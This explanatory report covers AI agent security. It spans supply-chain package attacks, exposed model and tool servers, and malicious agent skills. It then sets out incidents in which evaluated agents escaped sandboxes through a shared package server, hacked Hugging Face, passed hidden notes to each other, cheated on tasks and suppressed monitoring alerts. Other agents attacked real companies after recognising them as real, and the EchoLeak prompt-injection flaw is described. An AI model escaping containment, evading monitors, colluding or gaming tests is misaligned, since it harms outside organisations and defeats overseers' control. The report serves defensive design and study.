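After an earlier package attack, OpenAI had started rolling out a setting that refuses packages published too recently. The two machines didn't have it yet, and OpenAI says it would have prevented the download. This seems likely because outside researchers reported the malicious packages within about half an hour, and even a one-day wait would have avoided them.

### The same attack with two kinds of credential

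Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was also affected. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) dates the first malicious code on its build servers to 19:21 UTC, less than two minutes after the first bad packages appeared. The company replaced the credentials it thought the malware had taken, but missed one. An attacker first used that credential 60 hours later, copied all the company's repositories and demanded a ransom. Grafana Labs refused to pay and found no unauthorised access to customers' production systems.

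Suppose the shop has 50 code repositories, and a malicious package runs in one of its build jobs. The job may hold a permanent read-write credential for all 50 repositories, or a read-write credential that covers one repository and expires after ten minutes.

| What the attacker tries | Permanent credential, 50 repositories | Ten-minute credential, one repository |
|---|---|---|
| Steal or change code during the job | Can reach all 50 | Can reach one |
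| Return 60 hours later | Succeeds if the shop missed the credential | Fails, because the credential has expired |
| Leave malicious code in the build cache | Gains little, because the stolen credential still works | Gets a new ten-minute credential from each job |

A short token lifetime would have stopped the attacker who returned to Grafana Labs, despite the company's clean-up mistake, but it helps much less against automated theft. At TanStack, the malware used the publishing token immediately, and two release jobs restored the same malicious files, so the attacker published a second set of packages a few minutes after the first.

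Limiting a credential's scope helps even against an attacker who acts at once. TanStack checked all 295 of its packages and found 42 affected, probably because the stolen token belonged to the release job of a single repository. Those 42 packages were still enough to reach many other companies, so access to one repository can be a very broad permission when that repository publishes popular software. In its account, TanStack also criticises the lack of any review before each release, which meant that any code running in the job could publish. Requiring a person to approve each release would add the second key that Saltzer and Schroeder recommend.

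Grafana Labs has since changed its build system along these lines. It required each repository to get short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials from a central service before normal work could resume there.

### What signed build records can stop

A signed build record lists the service, source code and settings used to build a package. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework sets requirements for these records and the services that produce them. The malicious TanStack packages had valid records, which listed the correct repository and release job.

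Writing for StepSecurity, a company that detected the attack, Kurmi (2026) described the records as meeting SLSA's Build Level 3. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) states instead that records from npm, the registry where TanStack publishes, reach only Level 2. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one build can't plant files in another's cache or reach the service's signing keys.

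SLSA has an interest in defending its framework, but its explanation fits TanStack's account. A service that met Level 3 would have blocked the poisoned cache, but it wouldn't have prevented the size-measuring job from running a stranger's code. It also wouldn't help if malicious code entered the release job through an infected package, because the record would accurately describe a build the attacker controlled.

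SLSA suggests an alarm for packages that appear during a failed release job, since both of TanStack's release jobs failed. The alarm would have caught this attack because the attacker's code broke the project's tests, which TanStack considers lucky. A more careful attacker could have left them working.

Build records are more useful when an attacker publishes from outside the normal build. The LiteLLM attackers uploaded their versions with a stolen credential. Halting Problems' *LiteLLM Python SDK PyPI Hijacking & Cascading Trust Failure*, a page on an anonymous site, describes the credential as long-lived. *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) notes that the fake versions had no matching release in LiteLLM's GitHub repository. If LiteLLM had signed all its releases and users had refused packages without a build record from that repository, the fake versions would have failed the check.

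### Model servers open to the internet

Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own machines, has no built-in login. When installed directly, it answers only requests from the same machine. The standard instructions for its Docker container make it answer on every network address instead, and tutorials often recommend the same setting for remote access. Anyone on the internet can then use the model unless a firewall blocks the connection. The Docker setting has much the same effect as Microsoft's decision to ship Windows 2000 with its web server switched on.

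Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned Ollama's default port on all public IPv4 addresses every day for a year. They found 10,473 open servers on the first day, in February 2025, and 16,059 on the last. Over the year, 152,137 different addresses answered at least once, so a total is hard to interpret without knowing the period it covers.

Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, while 10.3% appeared on at least 90. The scan counts a server again if its provider moves it to a new address, so the yearly total probably overstates the number of servers, and the day counts probably understate how long each one stays open.

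Few owners seem to upgrade an old installation. Xu and colleagues chose five known vulnerabilities and tracked the addresses running versions from before each fix. By the end of the study, only 0.43% to 2.90% of these addresses had upgraded, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. For one vulnerability that let attackers bypass authentication, the share of servers on older versions fell from 61% to 41% in two months. Most of that drop came from new servers running newer software. This is some of the best evidence that decisions made at installation last, although the study could have missed upgrades on servers that changed address.

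Ray, which spreads computing work across many machines, has a similar problem with more serious consequences. Anyone who can reach its management interface without a login can run any code on the cluster. Ray's maintainers say it should run only on a strictly controlled network. Version 2.52.0 added a login token, but OSV's *Ray's New Token Authentication is Disabled By Default* (2025) records that users have to turn it on. GitLab's advisory database adds that Ray's developer plans to enable the token by default in a future release.

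Oligo Security's *ShadowRay 2.0* reports more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet and describes attackers who turned vulnerable servers into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Oligo sells security products, so its count needs independent confirmation. The attacks show that criminals use this weakness, but they don't show what share of the exposed servers has been taken over.

A scan alone can't establish whether an exposed server matters. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) sampled 384 Ollama services. Of these, 289 listed their models without requiring a login, but only 220 generated text without one. A server that generates text may be a hobbyist's experiment, a decoy for observing attackers, or part of a business. Ollama's interface also lets callers create and delete models, so an intruder might replace the model that answers a shop's customers.

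A scan can't show whether anyone has attacked a server. Xu and colleagues requested only each server's version and list of models, which could be the same before and after an intrusion. Detecting an attack would require the owner's logs or an examination of the machine. Their scan also missed servers that use another port or an IPv6 address, so it can't give the total number of exposed servers.

### Scans of tool servers

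MCP servers provide tools to agents, and researchers have scanned both the servers and their source code. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites more than 21,000 servers detectable on the public internet. In July 2026, its researchers confirmed that 640 of the servers they found were in real use and actively tested 414. They reported 68 vulnerabilities and found that 91.8% of the tested servers didn't use OAuth, a standard way of granting access to an account.

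The 91.8% figure is hard to interpret because a server without OAuth may use another kind of login or offer public information that needs no protection. It is more worrying that 687 tools on the confirmed servers could run system commands without access controls. The study also found that 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared within three days. The researchers take this as a sign that developers deploy servers without a security review, but a server can also disappear because it was temporary or moved.

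Source code scans can cover more servers, but someone has to check their accuracy. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) flagged 377 servers in one registry, and a manual check of 41 found four false alarms. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) checked 294 findings of seven kinds from its scanner. For unpinned dependencies (packages without a fixed version), 39 of 42 findings were correct, so the true share is plausibly between 81% and 98%. One person checked 120 files that the scanner hadn't flagged and found real problems in two.

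These results measure precision, the share of alarms that are correct. When most items are harmless, precision can differ greatly from the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless items that a scanner flags. Accuracy also depends on what a scanner examines. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) found that one existing scanner often treated the mere ability to open files as evidence of a compromise. Another relied on the descriptions of servers' tools, so it missed flaws in the underlying code.

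### Skills that are careless and skills that are hostile

Skills are a harder case, because they combine instructions for the agent with programs it may run. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) scanned 31,132 skills from two marketplaces and flagged 26.1% as having at least one vulnerability. On 200 skills that people had labelled by hand, 86.7% of the scanner's alarms were correct, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. If it performed equally well on the rest, the true share would be

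26.1% × 0.867 / 0.825 ≈ 27.4%.

The scanner's false alarms and misses nearly cancel out, so the figure of about one in four seems reasonable for the weaknesses it looked for, though a skill with a weakness may only be badly written.

A later study, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), examined 98,380 skills for malicious behavior, according to *SkillProbe* (2026), and confirmed 157 (0.16%) as malicious by running them, according to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026). *Do Not Mention This to the User* attributes 54.1% of the malicious skills to a single actor, so the rate depends heavily on one attacker's activity. The rate could also be too low, because a malicious skill might run harmlessly during testing.

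The risk also varies between marketplaces. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report that one campaign planted more than 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, about 20% of that registry. A ClawHub user at that time would have learned little about the danger from an average across several large marketplaces.

Marketplaces can scan skills automatically, but some scanners are very inaccurate. *MalSkillBench* (2026) tested several on a collection of about 3,900 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones, judging by its reported counts. SkillScan-Security caught 84.0% of the malicious skills but also flagged about 63% of the harmless ones. Skill Security Scan caught only 8.7% of the malicious skills and flagged about 21% of the harmless ones, so in this collection the skills it flagged were less likely to be malicious than the ones it didn't flag.

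At the 0.16% rate, a marketplace of 10,000 skills would contain about 16 malicious ones. If SkillScan-Security performed as it did on the benchmark, it would catch about 13 of them and raise roughly 6,300 false alarms. That is too many to review carefully, and a marketplace that blocked every flagged skill would lose most of its harmless ones.

*Beyond Maliciousness* explains that the standard format for skills has an optional list of pre-approved tools but doesn't require authors to declare everything a skill might do, so the shop can't rely on a skill's description to be complete. The shop would have to set the limits itself by running the skill in a sandbox with only the files and network addresses it needs.

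*MalSkillBench* collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, and 607 of them contained instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite before starting an apparently harmless task. A sandbox that blocked downloads from unapproved addresses would stop many of these installations, even if the agent tried to follow the instructions. It wouldn't protect an employee who followed the same instructions on their own computer, outside the sandbox.

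## What incident reports show

A detailed incident report can help identify the design decision that left a system open to attack. Two of the three cases here began when OpenAI and Anthropic were testing how well their own models could hack. The models broke into the computers of real organisations, with no outside attacker involved.

### OpenAI's shared package server

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. According to the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), each agent worked in its own container with no direct internet access. The company had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

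The agents still had to install software packages. OpenAI didn't want them to contact public package sites, so it supplied packages from an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory. Many research workloads used this server with the same credential.

Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model exploited previously unknown flaws in a package server to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to their test tasks. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

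An internal package server is much safer than giving every agent open internet access, but this one could itself download from the internet. An agent that took control of it therefore gained the internet access OpenAI had denied it. One agent took over the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, and the agent got out through the package server instead.

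Sharing the server made this worse, as one would expect from Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism. The agents used the shared credential to leave each other notes on the server, without exploiting any flaw, and later exchanged passwords and methods this way. If one run in 10,000 finds a way out, the chance of at least one escape in 10,000 independent runs is about 63% (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). When agents can exchange notes, the first to escape can also tell the others how to do it.

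OpenAI could have used a server with no outside connection, filled in advance with approved packages that agents could read but not add to. An agent that took control of that server wouldn't have gained direct internet access. But someone would have had to load every package the tests needed, and agents this capable might have found another shared service to exploit. Still, relying on Artifactory to have no unknown flaws was risky. Willison points out that the release notes for one later version credit OpenAI with reporting eight vulnerabilities.

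### Warnings before the breach

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI's own report gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the notes and reaching the internet without permission | Its report describes no immediate response |
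| 27 June | An alert led responders to an evaluation that was using the package server for messages and as a stepping stone into the network | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had administrator-level control of the package server | Rebuilt the server, blocked the known flaws and removed the shared credential from new workloads |
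| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual account activity | Stopped the evaluation and connected it to the Hugging Face breach the next day |

In its response on 5 July, OpenAI repaired the flaws it knew about, but agents could still use a server with internet access. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July. OpenAI attributes the escape that led to Hugging Face to a separate flaw in the same product. This is only one case, but it suggests that fixing individual flaws was a poor substitute for changing the design.

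OpenAI's monitoring raised alarms before the breach. The company says that on 5 July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the notes or understand their significance, and that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. More sensors wouldn't have helped much on 27 June, because responders had already identified the evaluation and let it continue.

### Hugging Face's own exposure

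Hugging Face's design affected how far the agents got. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had identified OpenAI's models as the source, traced the intrusion to the part of its platform that processes datasets. A malicious dataset could run code there, much as a malicious model file can run code on the machine that loads it. The agents then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. OpenAI says they went from one compromised worker to administrative access across multiple clusters in under 13 hours.

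Narrow permissions limited some of the agents. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent obtained a machine's temporary credentials, but Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for broader information and secrets. Other agents found credentials with wider access.

Hugging Face removed the two ways a dataset could run code, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also tightened the rules on what can run in its clusters. The attack had spread over a weekend, and the company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

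Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, whose safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, running on Hugging Face's own machines. Hugging Face recommends having such a model ready before an incident.

### Whether the sandbox or the model failed

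In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Horatau (2026) blames the sandbox, arguing that giving every agent access to a shared component with a network connection was "just bad design" and that designers of modern sandboxes assume an attacker will eventually get through. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise recommends long-established remedies, such as isolating whatever runs code and using short-lived credentials.

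The California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in November 2026. The office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has tested these allegations.

OpenAI accepts that its security controls needed strengthening, but it also describes the models' behaviour as misaligned, meaning they acted against its intentions. In its report, OpenAI draws lessons for both security and alignment and does not rank the two failures.

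There is good evidence that training contributed. OpenAI found that one of the research model's training runs had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking out of their assigned task, and that agents probed forbidden infrastructure more often as training went on. In one task, an agent copied the hidden program it was supposed to recreate and was rewarded for it.

The tests also gave agents a reason to cheat. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* cites an analysis by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. They found that an agent received the same failing score whether it admitted it couldn't solve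 a task or got caught cheating, so it lost nothing by trying to cheat.

The software around the model made a large difference too. After the incident, OpenAI reran the tests with the harness and system prompt from its products and found that the model's tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. But a system prompt influences what the model tries to do without limiting what it can reach, so these tests don't isolate the effect of architecture. The results are also preliminary and come from OpenAI itself.

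The agents seem to have kept trying because of their training, but they eventually succeeded because of the sandbox. Harmful intent alone wasn't enough, since an agent tried to reach the internet through the package server in early May and failed. Horatau has the better argument about what OpenAI should have planned for, because a company that turns off safeguards to test agents' hacking ability has to expect them to hack.

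### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the affected research environment on 20 July or soon after, and later announced broader changes:

- Network access: research systems may connect only to approved destinations. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet even indirectly, except through a cached service that some of them need. Separate firewalls enforce these limits, and workloads shouldn't be able to change them.
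- Confinement: high-risk code runs in virtual machines, with one set of network limits around the sandbox and another around the whole cluster.
- Testing: OpenAI uses its own models to look for flaws and to check that its controls still work. It plans to make these simulated attacks continuous.
- Monitoring: the company is adding more sensors, decoys that trigger an alarm, and automated review of models' reasoning and actions. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity.

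The first two changes address the design flaw directly, because they treat a supporting service as a possible way out. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Given what happened on 27 June, the pausing rule may matter more than the extra alerts.

A later incident suggests that the changes helped but were incomplete. *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (IBTimes UK) reports California's allegation that on 20 September an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, compared with a week for the Hugging Face breach. But the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours before reviewers intervened. In August, OpenAI had said its tools for halting evaluations quickly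 were still under development.

Monitoring also has to be protected from the agents it monitors. The Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), reports that the lawsuit cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that it had discovered agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

### An open connection at Anthropic

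OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The earliest incident occurred in April.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access. But the testing environment, which came from an outside company called Irregular, did have internet access.

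The three incidents involved different models:

- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, but found a real company whose web domain had the same name. It extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none of them did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model considered that the registry might be real, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
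- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after it concluded that the target was real.

Claude mostly used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. It didn't need to escape, because the connection was already open.

This was a failure of configuration, since the environment allowed traffic that the test was supposed to exclude. It was also a failure of ownership. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about it, but doesn't explain exactly what each had assumed. According to Anthropic, someone could have checked every route to the internet before the tests began, watched the logs during the tests, or reviewed the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly afterwards. When two companies share a system, each can easily assume that the other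 has done these checks.

Telling a model that it has no internet access does not block a connection, and in these tests the false statement made things worse by leading Claude to treat real companies as part of the game. A network block would have stopped all three incidents regardless of how the model interpreted its situation, because each required an internet connection.

One of the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's package was a security company's scanner, which installed new packages to check them for malware. Claude's code stole credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into the company's infrastructure. A machine meant to run untrusted packages shouldn't hold credentials that give access to other systems.

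Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a failure of the harness and operations than of alignment. That seems mostly right, but it is also the more comfortable conclusion for a company that sells models. Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, and Anthropic says Mythos 5's behaviour fell short of ideal. The newest model behaved best, which might mean better training reduces the harm. But Anthropic cautions that three separate incidents aren't a controlled comparison, and even the newest model broke in before it stopped.

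### What one in 23,500 means

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude broke into a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500. This is the rate across all the runs reviewed, not the chance that Claude attacks someone when it is able to.

The 141,006 runs are evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic doesn't say how many of them had an open connection, or in how many Claude found and used one. If, hypothetically, only 600 had an open connection, the rate among those runs would be one in 100. The rate therefore depends heavily on a number Anthropic hasn't published.

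The six runs aren't independent either. Four came from the same exercise, in which the fictional company happened to share its name with a real website. With a different name, there might have been only two. The rate also doesn't apply to ordinary customers, who use Claude with additional safeguards and seldom ask it to break into systems.

The total number of incidents may be more useful than the rate when deciding how carefully to isolate a test. A laboratory that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect rare events, and each of these incidents affected an outside organisation.

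### EchoLeak

Unlike the previous two cases, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) involved prompt injection. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails, files and chats. The security firm Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025.

Copilot had all three parts of the lethal trifecta. It read emails from strangers, it had access to the user's private documents, and it could send data out because its answers could make the user's software contact an outside web address. An attacker could therefore steal information by sending an email, without the user clicking on anything.

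The outgoing connection was the most practical part to restrict, since most office workers need the other two. Stopping answers from loading content from unapproved addresses would cause users little inconvenience, although an attacker might still find an approved address that passes data on. Labels like those FIDES uses would add another protection.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that a widely used product was vulnerable, but not that a criminal exploited the flaw.

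### How the cases compare

The attacks required very different levels of skill. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws, while Anthropic's agents used an open connection and weak passwords. EchoLeak required carefully chosen wording but no access to the victim's network.

In all three cases, the builders had left a route out of the system that they didn't know about or didn't treat as dangerous. The shop could look for such routes by trying to contact an outside address from inside the agent's environment, both directly and through every service the agent can use. For example, if its courier-tracking tool will fetch any web page, the agent has internet access even if its container doesn't. This test would have revealed Anthropic's open connection. It would also have drawn attention to the internet access of OpenAI's package server, though it wouldn't have revealed the server's unknown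 flaws.

Both AI companies had deliberately turned off protections their customers get. Anthropic says its product safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, and OpenAI says an automated reviewer from its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Both claims are plausible, but if they are true, the companies removed one layer of protection for these tests without making sure the remaining one was strong enough. The shop would take the same risk if it tested its agent with the refund cap turned off and the agent still connected to the real payment service.

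A better model would probably have helped in all three cases, though by different amounts. Anthropic's newest model stopped on its own, and a model that resisted planted instructions would have made EchoLeak harder to exploit. Neither improvement would have closed the route to a later model or another attacker.

### Who writes the reports

The organisation that made the mistake often writes the most detailed account of it. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote the main report on their own failure. Both had logs that outsiders lacked, but also had reasons to emphasise some causes over others. OpenAI describes its agents' abilities as a "critical shift", which makes the breach seem harder to foresee. California's lawyers, who have to show that OpenAI is to blame, describe the same breach as predictable.

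Admissions in an incident report are easier to believe when they hurt the company that published it. OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent the on-call advice of 27 June, and Anthropic didn't have to reveal that Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real target.

OpenAI's account has had some outside scrutiny. The security company CrowdStrike validated key findings, although OpenAI says its outside experts were retained to assist its lawyers. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, examined the agents' behaviour separately. Breached.company reports that they took no payment. It counts their review as one of four independent accounts, alongside those from OpenAI, Hugging Face and JFrog. However, Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem, so the four accounts are not fully independent of one another.

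Accounts also change as investigators learn more. Hugging Face first said it was still assessing whether the attack had affected customer data. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, recovered from a sandbox the agents had used and matched against Hugging Face's own logs. IBTimes UK adds that this work identified five customer datasets the agents had accessed. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns against reading too much into statements that investigators found no evidence, since finding no large theft in the logs they reviewed doesn't prove that no data left.

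Many incidents never become public. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that the company had disclosed 27 of these incidents by the time of the lawsuit, or about a third at most. Losing control doesn't necessarily mean a successful attack, and the public cases may be the most serious ones or just the ones that outsiders noticed. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July hadn't detected the intrusions themselves and might never have found out without the company's review.

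Any claim that a better design would have prevented an incident is a judgement about something that didn't happen. The claim is most convincing for Anthropic, because none of the three intrusions could have happened without an internet connection. It is weaker for OpenAI, whose agents might have found another way out of a better sandbox. Hindsight also makes the weak point look more obvious than it was. Other companies may run shared package servers without incident, and nobody has compared them with OpenAI to measure how much the design raises the risk.

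## Security review during development

OpenAI and Anthropic repaired their test environments after agents had attacked other organisations from them. A security review looks for weak points earlier, while developers are still planning or building a system. It can take place at several stages, and a problem hidden at one stage may be obvious at another.

### From requirements to release

Review starts with the requirements, when the builders write down what the system is for, what data it needs and what would count as serious harm. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published in November 2023 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and about 20 other agencies, ask builders to be confident that AI is the right way to do the task. The shop, for example, could have ordinary software refund every parcel the courier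 reports as lost. A customer's messages can't influence that software, and the agent would handle only the harder cases.

The next step is the design review, in which the builders draw the system's parts and connections, mark the trust boundaries, and use a threat model to work out what could go wrong at each boundary. The UK National Cyber Security Centre wants them to consider what happens if an AI component "behaves unexpectedly", so the review should also cover harm that occurs without an attacker. Reviewers can do all of this from a plan, before anyone has written code.

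Once there is code, reviewers check that it does what the design requires and that its packages and model files are safe to load. These checks find different problems from a design review. If a design gives 50 agents the same password, a scanner will find no bug in code that follows the design. But a design review would not have caught that OpenClaw's audit tool missed a risky command when the command's opening bracket was on the next line.

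Testers then attack the working system, a practice called red teaming. They try the attacks listed in the threat model, and any unlisted attack that succeeds reveals a gap in the threat model.

Someone with the power to block a release has to decide beforehand whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that top executives ignored a warning two employees emailed them months before OpenAI's agents broke out. The employees worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing.

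Developers can release an agent in stages. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that Australia's signals intelligence agency advises organisations to give agents more autonomy only as their confidence grows. The shop could have employees approve every refund for the first month, then let the agent pay refunds of up to £5 without approval, and later raise the limit to £20.

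Changes after release can invalidate a review's conclusions. The UK National Cyber Security Centre points out that new data, models or prompts can change how a system behaves, and suggests treating a major update like a new version. For agents, a new tool or a wider permission matters at least as much, because it changes what a hijacked model can do. Reviewing the whole system after every small change would be slow, so it helps to record in advance which decisions to revisit after which changes.

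### A design review of the shop's agent

Suppose the shop reviews its customer-service agent before building it. The reviewers first draw the system and number its trust boundaries.

```
customers' emails ---+
                     +--[1]--> harness + model --[2]--> order, refund and email tools
saved memory --------+               |
                                    [3]
                                     |
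                         courier-tracking component ---> courier's website
```

Text from strangers enters at boundary 1, either directly or through something the agent saved earlier. At boundary 2, the model's requests become actions on the shop's money and records. At boundary 3, a supplier's code runs and sends its results back to the agent.

The reviewers then look for ways to cross each boundary and find three threats. A stranger might ask about a customer's order and receive that customer's home address. A dishonest customer might talk the model into refunds they aren't owed. An attacker might take over the courier-tracking component.

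The third threat resembles an invented scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). An organisation has an agent that sorts support tickets and adds a supplier's scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges. The system checks permissions only when it starts up, so an attacker who compromises the component can keep using the old permissions and then move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

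| Threat | Decision | Test | Change that reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger gets another customer's address | Prevent it: the order tool returns only the verified sender's orders | Request every order number in turn | Employees start forwarding customers' emails to the agent |
| A dishonest customer gets refunds | Accept it within limits: £20 per refund and £200 per day, with employees handling the rest | Request 500 refunds in one day | The shop raises a limit or adds a tool that issues vouchers |
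| An attacker takes over the courier component | Contain it: the component runs separately, holds none of the shop's credentials, contacts only the courier and returns a status from a fixed list | Substitute a component that looks for credentials and contacts other addresses | The component needs another address, a credential or free-text output |

All three controls are outside the model, so the shop can test them without it. A simple script can take the model's place and send the most harmful requests possible. If the tools reject those requests, they should also reject a hijacked model's. For this to work, the harness has to give the order tool the email sender's identity, because a hijacked model could supply a false one.

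The changes in the last column introduce risks that are easy to miss. If an employee forwards a customer's email, the employee becomes the verified sender, and employees can look up any order. An instruction hidden in the forwarded text could then expose any customer's address. The daily limit counts only refunds, so it doesn't restrict vouchers.

Accepting a risk also requires calculating the possible loss. A fraudster who reached the £200 daily limit every day would take £73,000 in a year. The shop should therefore alert an employee whenever the agent reaches the limit, and record who agreed to the figure.

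A compromised courier component could still cause a refund by reporting a delivered parcel as lost. The £200 limit applies to those refunds too, so the second decision also reduces the harm from the third threat.

If the shop changed the model, it wouldn't need to revisit the first or third decision, because those controls should hold whatever the model does. The change would affect the second, since a model that is easier to trick would reach the daily limit more often and leave more honest customers waiting for an employee. The shop should repeat its adversarial tests with the new model, because experiments on agents' structure found that the same design can behave very differently with another model.

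The reviewers would still have to consider threats beyond these three, such as false entries in the agent's memory and promises it makes to customers that the shop can't keep.

### What governments recommend

The UK National Cyber Security Centre's 2023 guidelines cover every kind of machine learning and already include much of what agents need. The agency asks builders to restrict the actions an AI component can trigger, apply least privilege and make the most secure settings the default. It also asks providers to take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain, who often can't assess the risks themselves. If a provider can't remove a risk, it should tell those users what they are accepting.

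On 1 May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released guidance on agentic AI (CISA, 2026). They recommend never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, and using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

Taken literally, that advice would rule out the shop's agent, which reads home addresses and pays out money. The shop could let the agent draft replies while employees handle refunds. It could also argue that its limits make each refund low-risk, though customers' addresses would still be sensitive. The advice seems sensible for an organisation with no other controls, but less useful to one that wants to know which controls would make a riskier task acceptable.

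In its guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate warns against checking an agent's authority only once, at start-up. Checking it every time the agent acts applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation. In another of the Directorate's invented scenarios, an attacker compromises a minor tool that a purchasing agent relies on, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted identity.

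One remedy, described in GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems*, is to give each agent its own identity, with its own keys and certificates. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* adds threat modelling, gradual deployment and human approval for high-impact actions. The agencies want organisations to manage these measures within their existing cyber security programmes. That should help small organisations, because they can extend the access rules they already have for employees instead of creating a separate process for AI.

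The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a general framework for developing software securely, and its publication SP 800-218A adapts that framework to generative AI models. The 2023 guidelines align closely with the general framework. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) lists NIST's newer work on standards for AI agents among the reasons to expect more compliance demands.

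### What the law requires

An organisation doesn't break the law just by ignoring the government guidance described so far. But the law firm Crowell & Moring recommends that organisations start building "defensible records of risk mitigation". The shop's table of threats and decisions would be a good start, as long as someone keeps it up to date.

Some of the legal duties apply to companies that develop the most capable models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles risks under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI commits under the EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on these models. OpenAI must also revise a report if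 further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

These triggers resemble the last column of the shop's table, but they apply to OpenAI's reports on its models. They don't require a shop that uses one of those models to review its own refund tool.

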